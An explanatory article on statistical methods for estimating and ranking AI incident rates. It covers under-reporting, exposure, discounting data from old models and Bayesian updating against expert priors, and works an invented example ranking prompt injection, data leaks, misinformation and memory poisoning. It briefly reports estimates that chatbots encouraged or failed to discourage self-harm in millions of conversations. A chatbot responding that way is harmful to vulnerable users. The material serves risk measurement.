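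A second list of incidents from outside the news would be more useful than another news database, and insurers could supply one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers pool their policyholders' incidents with public ones. The insurers' list and the news list would still not be fully independent, because a lawsuit can bring an incident to both the insurer and the press.

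Audits avoid the independence problem. If auditors read a random sample of a company's conversations and find 40 leaks of customer data, two of which were already in a public database, r is about 5%. With only two matches, the 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 17%, so a rate corrected with this r would be uncertain by a factor of almost 30. The estimate of r is useful for similar companies that nobody has audited, since the audited company's own rate can be calculated directly from the sample.

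The EU AI Office or a national authority will soon be able to make a similar comparison by checking what share of the serious incidents it receives also appear in the public databases. It could publish one percentage for each type of failure without revealing any company's report. These percentages would probably be too high for minor failures, which get less press, but they would still be better than anything available now, since nobody appears to have published an estimate of r for AI incidents in general.

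### Rising counts and unknown use

Automated vehicles are the best case, because US companies must report crashes and the industry publishes some mileage. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counts 537 reported crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.4. Part of the 2025 mileage is extrapolated from the total published by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% by miles and 68% by crash reports. Using only the 49% share gives a rate of roughly 4.4, and using only the 68% share gives roughly 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the rate probably did fall even though the number of reported crashes nearly doubled.

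No official count exists of either chatbot use or the harm it causes. The same framework estimates that US users sought support over self-harm or suicidal thoughts in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. It estimates that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
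| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Estimated share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.6 |

A reader of the database would conclude that the problem had tripled, but someone choosing between chatbots would want to know that each relevant conversation had become much safer. The estimates are rough because the researchers extended OpenAI's figures for its own users and models to every other chatbot. They still come closest to measuring under-reporting, with about one recorded case per million harmful responses. That ratio is a poor guide to how many deaths go unrecorded, because deaths are far more likely to reach the news than a bad answer that nobody acted on.

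Trout and colleagues compared an index of incidents with an index of use for the most advanced AI systems, and found that use had grown faster. That could mean these systems have become safer per use, or that journalists cover a shrinking share of failures as failures become routine. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the volume of AI news is a poor substitute for exposure, because a wave of product launches would lower the share without preventing any harm.

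Exposure is even harder to estimate for deliberate attacks, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and most failed attempts go unreported. When data on exposure or harm are missing, the framework relies on experts to give a plausible range, but it allows no conclusion if the range is wider than a hundredfold. Applying it produced no conclusion on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms or on deepfake scams. Exposure is a good subject for expert judgment because a company's usage figures could later show that the experts were wrong.

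### Forecasts of the count

Incident counts depend on AI use, danger and press attention, so a forecast based on past counts predicts their combined effect. One project fitted a Poisson regression to the AI Incident Database's yearly totals, with a change of trend in 2021, and predicted 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. The team tested the method by training it on earlier years and forecasting 2022 to 2024. In 2024, when counts surged, the method did much better than a simple average of recent years, but it didn't beat that average every year. The team also used the errors from these tests to set the width of its forecast ranges, so the tests can't show whether the ranges are reliable.

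Over five years, the forecast implies growth of 43% to 62% a year. Reported incidents rose by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in *TIME*. A Cybernews count reported by TechRound put the 2025 total at 346, up 48% from 233. The forecast therefore mostly extends the recent trend, and will hold as long as AI use, news coverage and editors' time keep growing at the same pace.

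Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database also revises its totals for past years. At least 37 of the entries added to the database between May and July 2026 are dated 2025. A forecast for 2025 that looked slightly too high in January 2026 could therefore turn out to be right by August, solely because of late entries.

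### Discounting incidents from old systems

Even a complete record of last year's incidents may describe a model that has since been replaced. OpenAI's tests of its models on difficult conversations about self-harm imply that ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired response in such conversations about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. An incident count from spring 2025 is therefore a poor guide to the model people were using that December.

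A power prior gives old data partial weight by raising their probability to a power a between 0 and 1. For n old incidents in exposure T, this means

(λⁿ e^(−λT))ᵃ = λ^(an) e^(−λaT)

so the old count and the old exposure are both multiplied by a, the same arithmetic that gave old reactors partial weight. The estimate becomes

(α + a × n_old + n_new) ÷ (β + a × T_old + T_new)

Suppose an old model had 60 incidents in 300 system-years, its replacement has had one incident in 50 system-years, and the analyst starts from a weak Gamma(0.5, 5) prior.

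| Weight of the old record (a) | Estimated rate per system-year |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.173 |
| 0.5 | 0.154 |
| 0.1 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0.027 |

The estimate changes more than sixfold depending on the choice of *a*, and the new model's record is too short to show which value is right. Tang and colleagues built a tool that scores how well an old incident matches a new product's technology, users and setting. A similar tool might help experts choose *a*, but theirs was trained on a language model's relevance ratings, which nobody has checked against later failures.

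If tests show how much a failure rate has changed, the analyst should scale the old incident count by that change rather than give it less weight. For example, if the rate fell from 60% to 8%, 30 old incidents would correspond to an expected four now. A power prior, which gives old data less weight, is for cases where something has changed but nobody knows in which direction or by how much.

Discounting older data at a steady rate also limits how much weight an incident record can carry. If an analyst halves the weight of data every six months, the data from 100 systems running continuously never count for more than about 72 system-years. Combined with an expert prior equivalent to 100 system-years, the data never get more than 42% of the weight. The experts' knowledge also goes out of date, so a prior from a 2024 panel needs its own discount. Multiplying the prior's α and β by the same fraction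 keeps its mean and widens its range.

The severity of incidents also changes. Trout and colleagues contrast the refund policies that AI systems invented in 2022 with the wrongful-death suits of 2025. They also report that the length of task an AI agent can finish alone has been doubling about every four months. They expect conventional insurance models to lag behind these changes and want insurers to base prices partly on current performance tests. These tests don't require years of incident data, but someone still has to estimate how test failures translate into real-world failures.

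### What defences hide

Incident records measure the risk that remains after people have tried to prevent it. Suppose attackers make 2,000 attempts a month to hijack a company's AI assistant, each attempt would succeed without defences, and filters stop 99.5% of them. Another failure, such as sending a document to the wrong customer, happens 40 times a month and has no defences. These are the two risks before and after mitigation:

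| Failure | Incidents a month without defences | Incidents a month with defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hijacked assistant | 2,000 | 10 |
| Misdirected document | 40 | 40 |

If the two incidents are equally severe, the misdirected document ranks first in the record, but the hijacked assistant would rank first by a factor of 50 without the filters. The hijacking risk is also much less stable. If attackers improve and the filters stop only 98% of attempts, hijackings rise to 40 a month, even though the filters still look almost perfect. A ranking based on last year's incidents does not show this instability.

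Public records rarely contain the information needed to work out the left-hand column. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects public reports of failures by AI agents, notes that publishers seldom report cases where controls worked. It doesn't use its counts to estimate how common failures are or how well controls work. Good defences can even raise a company's count, because the monitoring that stops most attacks also detects those that get through, which a careless competitor would miss.

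A company can estimate its own risk before mitigation by attacking a copy of the system with the filters switched off, or from logs of blocked attempts, which are near misses of the kind that reactor analysts score. The chatbot estimates allow a rough version of the same calculation. If the 60% rate of early 2025 had lasted all year, the 12 million conversations would have produced about 7.2 million harmful responses instead of 4 million. Better models and safeguards apparently prevented the other 3.2 million, which no incident database records.

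## One set of AI failure modes ranked three ways

The three methods can put the same four failures in three different orders. Suppose a company wants to rank prompt injection, leaks of customer data, misinformation and persistent memory poisoning in the AI assistants it runs, and can afford new defences against only two of these failures. All the numbers are invented. Rates are incidents per 1,000 system-years, and the expert columns give each expert's mean estimate.

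| Failure mode | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Incidents recorded | System-years | Observed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 10 | 14 | 60 | 20,000 | 3 |
| Data leaks | 8 | 6 | 4 | 140 | 20,000 | 7 |
| Misinformation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 160 | 20,000 | 8 |
| Memory poisoning | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Memory poisoning has only 500 system-years because few of the assistants have had memory for long.

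The fixed-weight blend takes 75% of the experts' plain average and 25% of the observed rate. For data leaks, that is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 7, or 6.25. Performance weighting uses only the experts' estimates. A was the most accurate on calibration questions and C the least, so A gets 70% of the weight, B 30% and C none. The leak estimate is then 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6, or 7.4. Bayesian updating starts from the performance-weighted estimates, treats each as a gamma prior worth 5,000 system-years, and adds the incident record, which for leaks is 140 incidents in 20,000 system-years. In units of 1,000 system-years, β is 5, and the leak estimate becomes (7.4 × 5 + 140) ÷ (5 + 20), or 7.08.

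| Failure mode | Fixed-weight blend | Performance weights | Bayesian updating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 8.25 (1st) | 7.2 (2nd) | 3.84 (4th) |
| Data leaks | 6.25 (2nd) | 7.4 (1st) | 7.08 (1st) |
| Misinformation | 3.5 (4th) | 2.7 (4th) | 6.94 (2nd) |
| Memory poisoning | 3.75 (3rd) | 4.3 (3rd) | 3.91 (3rd) |

With either of the first two methods, the company would buy defences against prompt injection and data leaks. With updating, it would buy defences against misinformation instead of prompt injection.

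### Why the orders differ

Prompt injection ranks first in the blend largely because of expert C, whose estimate of 14 raises the plain average to 10. Removing C and giving A more weight lowers the estimate to 7.2, just below data leaks. Adding the incident record lowers it further, to 3.84, because 20,000 system-years produced only 60 incidents, compared with the 144 implied by the experts' 7.2.

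Misinformation moves the other way. All three experts put it at 3 or less, so no weighting of the experts can raise it above 3, and giving the observed 8 a quarter of the weight still leaves it in last place. Updating moves it up because it gives the record 80% of the weight.

Data leaks stay near 7 throughout because the experts and the incident record roughly agree. Memory poisoning stays third because there is hardly any incident data to update on, so its data weight is 0.5/5.5, or 9%.

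After updating on the incident record, the expert weights matter much less for prompt injection, but nearly as much as before for memory poisoning. The weights cut the prompt injection estimate by 2.8 before the update, but starting from equal weights instead would change the updated estimate by only 0.56, to 4.4. For memory poisoning, starting from equal weights would move the updated estimate from 3.91 to 4.55, almost the full difference the weights made before the update.

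### What a fixed quarter implies

A fixed data weight of 25% matches the Bayesian answer only when T/(T + β) is 1/4, or T = β/3. With a prior worth 5,000 system-years, T would have to be about 1,670 system-years. The company has twelve times that much exposure for three of its failures and less than a third of that much for memory poisoning.

The blend weights expert judgment as three times the available exposure, so the experts' estimates count as 60,000 system-years of experience for prompt injection and 1,500 for memory poisoning. The experts probably don't know forty times as much about prompt injection as about memory poisoning.

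OWASP's quarter doesn't correspond to a fixed number of system-years, because Lambros and Wilson blend standardized scores instead of rates, and the influence of a standardized score depends on how far apart the other risks are. Treating the experts' order as evenly spaced votes and standardizing both sources gives 0.89 for prompt injection, 0.53 for data leaks, −0.69 for memory poisoning and −0.73 for misinformation. This is the same order as in the rate blend.

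Waymo's crashes are a real case with known exposure. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) combined each city's own crash rate with the four-city average of 5.59 crashes per million miles. Actuaries call the weight given to a city's own data "credibility". The four-city average serves as the prior because there are no expert estimates here.

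| City | Crashes | Million miles | Own rate | Data weight | Combined rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |

Austin looks clearly worst by its own rate, but after weighting it is level with Los Angeles and San Francisco. Weighting each city's own data at a fixed 25% would have left Austin highest, at 6.7. No other fixed weight would have changed the order, because all four cities share one prior mean.

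The weights imply a prior strength of about 56 million miles, which is surprisingly high because chance alone would leave a rate based on 74 crashes uncertain by only about a quarter either way. But Jang also measured how much rates varied between software versions and periods within each city, and a city's record counts for less when that variation is large. The mileage is also an estimate, because Jang divided recent miles between cities in proportion to their share of all miles to the end of 2025. This would understate the miles, and so overstate the crash rate, of the city where service had grown fastest.

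### Conflict, reporting and severity

The updated order in the invented example is less precise than it looks, because several of its inputs could easily be wrong. The clearest sign is the count of 160 misinformation incidents. The prior predicted 54, give or take 16, so the count is about 6.5 standard deviations too high, and the prior gave a count that large a probability of about 3 in a million. The absence of memory poisoning incidents is much less surprising, since the prior gave it a 13% chance.

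With a conflict that severe, 6.94 is a compromise between two numbers that can't both be right. If the experts had pictured only false answers that lead to court cases, the analyst could replace their prior with a very weak one, and misinformation would rise to 7.95 and rank first. If half of the 160 records turned out to describe deepfakes unrelated to the company's assistants, the estimate would fall to 3.74 and misinformation would rank last. Someone should read a sample of those records before the company spends any money.

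Prompt injection also conflicts with its prior, but less strongly. Its 60 incidents are about three standard deviations below the expected 144. Under-reporting could explain the gap. If only a quarter of prompt injections are reported, 20,000 system-years of use count as 5,000. The estimate then becomes (36 + 60) ÷ (5 + 5), or 9.6, and prompt injection ranks first. It ranks first whenever its reporting probability is below about 43% and the other failures are fully reported. If only a quarter of every kind of incident is reported, data leaks (17.7) and misinformation (17.4) still rank well above it.

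The reporting probability should come from an audit or another outside check, not from the incident count itself. If the analyst starts with even odds on full reporting and quarter reporting, the count of 60 raises the odds of quarter reporting to about 120 to 1. But nearly all of that comes from trusting the experts' 7.2. With a prior worth 1,000 system-years instead of 5,000, the same count gives odds of less than 3 to 1. If analysts inferred the reporting probability this way, they could attribute almost any low count like this to underreporting whenever the panel was confident.

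So far the ranking covers frequency alone. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, note that for AI agents most failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. Suppose the average incident costs 1 unit for prompt injection, 2 for a data leak, 0.5 for misinformation and 5 for memory poisoning. Expected harm per 1,000 system-years is then:

| Failure mode | Fixed-weight blend | Performance weights | Bayesian updating |
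| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory poisoning | 18.8 | 21.5 | 19.5 |
| Data leaks | 12.5 | 14.8 | 14.2 |
| Prompt injection | 8.3 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Misinformation | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.5 |

All three methods now produce the same order. A company with these severities could stop arguing about how to combine the sources and instead check the severity of 5 assigned to memory poisoning, which ranks first only if its severity is above about 3.6. Memory poisoning has no recorded incidents, so its rank depends almost entirely on expert judgment of both its rate and its severity.

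### How much the prior strength matters

The choice of β = 5 was arbitrary. Other values give these updated rates:

| Prior worth (system-years) | Prompt injection | Data leaks | Misinformation | Memory poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3.20 | 7.02 | 7.75 | 2.87 |
| 5,000 | 3.84 | 7.08 | 6.94 | 3.91 |
| 20,000 | 5.10 | 7.20 | 5.35 | 4.20 |
| 60,000 | 6.15 | 7.30 | 4.03 | 4.26 |

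Data leaks rank first unless the prior is worth less than about 4,300 system-years, in which case misinformation ranks first. Misinformation stays above prompt injection until the prior is worth about 22,000 system-years. Both results are fairly easy to defend, because few people would claim that three experts' judgment is worth 22,000 system-years of observation. The order of prompt injection and memory poisoning is much more fragile. Memory poisoning ranks higher only if the prior is worth between about 1,700 and 6,000 system-years, and nobody could estimate β well enough to rely on that.

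Using a single β for all four failures is also a simplification. A and B estimate 6 and 10 for prompt injection. In a linear pool, that disagreement alone gives the prior a variance of 3.36, even if each expert is completely sure. Since β is the mean divided by the variance, it can't exceed 7.2/3.36, or about 2,100 system-years. At that limit, the estimate for prompt injection falls from 3.84 to 3.4. The experts nearly agree about memory poisoning, so their disagreement doesn't limit β there, but they may agree about a new attack only because they have read the same papers.

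The incident record can also be weaker evidence than it looks, because one flaw often causes a cluster of incidents. Pan and colleagues looked for such clusters in 479 cases where self-driving test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode. The monthly counts varied about twice as much as chance would predict for Waymo and three times as much for Pony AI, but hardly more than chance for Cruise and Zoox. Once they allowed for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the apparent fall in Waymo's rate from no trend.

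If the company's incident counts vary twice as much as chance predicts, an analyst can roughly allow for the extra variation by halving both the counts and the exposure. The estimates are then 7.1 for data leaks, 6.2 for misinformation, 4.4 for prompt injection and 4.1 for memory poisoning, which ranks last.

### From estimates to rank distributions

A ranked list of the four updated rates would put data leaks first and prompt injection last, and leave readers to guess how firm those places are. Sorting many draws from the posteriors gives the rank distributions:

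| Failure mode | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data leaks | 57% | 43% | under 1% | under 1% | 1.4 |
| Misinformation | 43% | 57% | under 1% | under 1% | 1.6 |
| Memory poisoning | under 1% | under 1% | 51% | 49% | 3.5 |
| Prompt injection | under 1% | under 1% | 49% | 51% | 3.5 |

The failure modes fall into two pairs, and within each pair either order is about equally likely. Even so, the table understates the uncertainty, because it assumes that the prior strength is correct, that every incident is reported and that incidents are independent.

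Wide rank distributions are normal even with good data. *csranks* (2024), which describes software for estimating uncertainty in ranks, ranks countries by their PISA mathematics scores and gives the United Kingdom a 95% range of 7th to 23rd. Ranges calculated for one chosen country are too narrow for a whole published table, because with dozens of countries a few will fall outside their ranges by chance. Simultaneous ranges, which aim to hold for every entry at once, correct for this.

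These draws can be summarised in several ways. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) ranks grant proposals by their average rank, on the grounds that sorting by posterior means ignores how uncertain each mean is. *A New Spatial Count Data Model with Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2020) gives each stretch of road a probability of being among the most dangerous 5%. The probability of a high rank is useful to a company buying a fixed number of defences. Here, data leaks and misinformation are each more than 99% likely to be in the top two by frequency.

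Neither summary should replace expected harm when severities differ widely. With fixed severities, memory poisoning has the highest expected harm in about 90% of draws. If its severity is instead uncertain, with a lognormal distribution that has a median of 5 and a 90% range from 1.25 to 20, it comes first in only about 64% of draws. Yet its average harm rises from 19.5 to 27.9 because the worst cases are so severe. A company that ranked risks by their probability of coming first would see a weaker case for defending against memory poisoning, even though its expected harm had risen.

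### A procedure for ranking failure modes

1. **Define the failures and the unit of exposure.** Pan and colleagues suggest miles, task-hours or tool calls, depending on the system. Decide how to merge categories, too. When OWASP folded a narrow risk into a broader one, Lambros and Wilson added the two incident rates but gave the merged risk the better of its two ranks in the vote. Experts who estimate rates avoid this mismatch, because rates can be added in both sources.

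2. **Ask each expert for rates and severities separately**, with a 90% range for each. Give every expert the same definitions that the people sorting the incidents will use.

3. **Pool the experts.** Start with equal weights in a linear pool, and use performance weights only if they do better on calibration questions held back for the test.

4. **Turn each pooled range into a prior strength.** Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006), in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, do this for bank losses. An expert who expects 0.5 losses a year, and is two-thirds sure that the true rate is between 0.25 and 0.75, has a prior worth about 6.8 years. One year without a loss lowers the estimate to 0.44, and a second lowers it to 0.39. Then read the prior back to the experts as an imaginary record. *Ratio of counts vs ratio of rates in Poisson processes* (2020) describes one prior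 as being like 5 counts in about 1.2 seconds. The company's prior for data leaks amounts to 37 leaks in 5,000 system-years, and an expert who finds that absurdly confident should widen her range.

5. **Prepare the record.** Multiply exposure by the reporting probability, discount data from older versions, and reduce the record's weight if incidents arrive in clusters. Leave a failure's record out if nobody can estimate its exposure, instead of entering a rate of zero.

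6. **Compare each count with what the prior predicted.** If the count is very surprising, look for a cause before updating. Write down any change to the prior and the reason for it.

7. **Draw thousands of complete sets of inputs**, including the reporting probabilities, severities and any doubtful prior strengths. Update the rates in each set, multiply by severity, and sort.

8. **Publish the rank distributions and the average harms**, with the order under at least one weaker and one stronger prior. Name the input that would change the top of the list most easily, so that readers know what to measure next.

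A spreadsheet can do all of this for four failure modes. Most of the work is eliciting the experts' judgments and reading the incident reports when a count is surprising.

### When a fixed blend is defensible

Some organisations can't follow that procedure because they have no exposure data, T, and therefore no rate to update. An analyst can still blend ranks or standardized counts at fixed weights, as OWASP did, to get a ranking that partly reflects the record. The result isn't a rate, so it can't be used to calculate expected harm, but it may be the best available summary for a public list that covers thousands of companies.

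Before settling for that, the analyst should see whether exposure can be estimated. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) covers 408,304 stretches of road in Ohio, of which only 31% have traffic counts. Its model estimates crash rates and the missing traffic together, predicting traffic from features such as road type, county and speed limit. In a simulation, filling in the traffic first and then treating it as known gave a badly wrong answer with a misleadingly narrow uncertainty range. An analyst could treat AI companies the same way, estimating missing usage from the few published figures and some facts about company size and product, provided the uncertainty carries through to the ranks.

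The Ohio data also show that dividing by exposure can mislead. Crashes rose more slowly than traffic, and doubling the traffic on a road was associated with only about 40% to 60% more crashes. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, a heavily used assistant will have a low incident rate per conversation partly because of its heavy use.

Incident records without exposure data can still help assess severity. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) studies insurance for AI agents, which has no systematic claims history yet. It uses outside loss records to check how large losses can be, but not to estimate how often they happen.

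Transparency is another common reason for fixed weights. A reader can easily check a 75–25 blend, and a committee can agree on the weights before anyone knows who will gain from them. Touzet and colleagues list difficulty and the subjective choice of prior among the drawbacks of Bayesian methods. In the company's example, moving the prior strength from 5,000 to 4,000 system-years would switch first place from data leaks to misinformation, so an analyst could choose the prior to get a preferred ranking. But a committee can prevent this by fixing β in advance, just as it would fix a percentage, and the updating formula is no longer than the blend. In 2006, Shevchenko and Wüthrich found banks combining loss rates with weights that experts had simply chosen, and recommended updating instead.

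The best statistical argument for fixed weights is that estimated ones can be worse. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research and concludes that simple averages of forecasts are hard to beat. In the large M4 forecasting contest, an equal-weight average came third for yearly data. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes one explanation, from the economists Smith and Wallis, that estimates of the best weights can be so noisy that they are further from the best weights than equal weights are.

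AI risk lists have very few past rounds from which to estimate weights. If a vote's errors are independent of an incident ranking's and have a third of the variance, the vote should get exactly 75% of the weight. An analyst who estimates that weight from five yearly rounds would have a 90% chance of getting a figure between 37% and 94%. Twenty rounds would narrow the range to between 59% and 86%. More elaborate ways of borrowing data have the same problem. Jang tried weighting Waymo's cities by how similar their streets are, and with four cities this predicted no better than treating them all alike. In simulations, it took about twelve cities to detect the advantage reliably.

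This research is stronger evidence against performance weights than against Bayesian updating, because it mostly compares equal weights with weights estimated from past errors. Bayesian updating needs no past rounds, since its data weight comes from exposure and the experts' stated uncertainty. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that two sets of weights must differ a great deal before their forecasts differ meaningfully. The choice of weights matters little for data leaks, where any weighting of the experts' average of 6 and the observed 7 gives nearly the same answer. It matters much more for misinformation, where the experts' average is 2, the observed rate is 8, and the data weight is 25% under one method and 80% under the other.

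Taken at face value, the case for simple averages supports a 50–50 split, not 75–25. Equal weights would put prompt injection and data leaks level at 6.5, misinformation at 5 and memory poisoning at 2.5. An organisation that wants to give experts three quarters of the weight needs a separate reason, such as evidence that some failures are missing from its incident record far more often than others.
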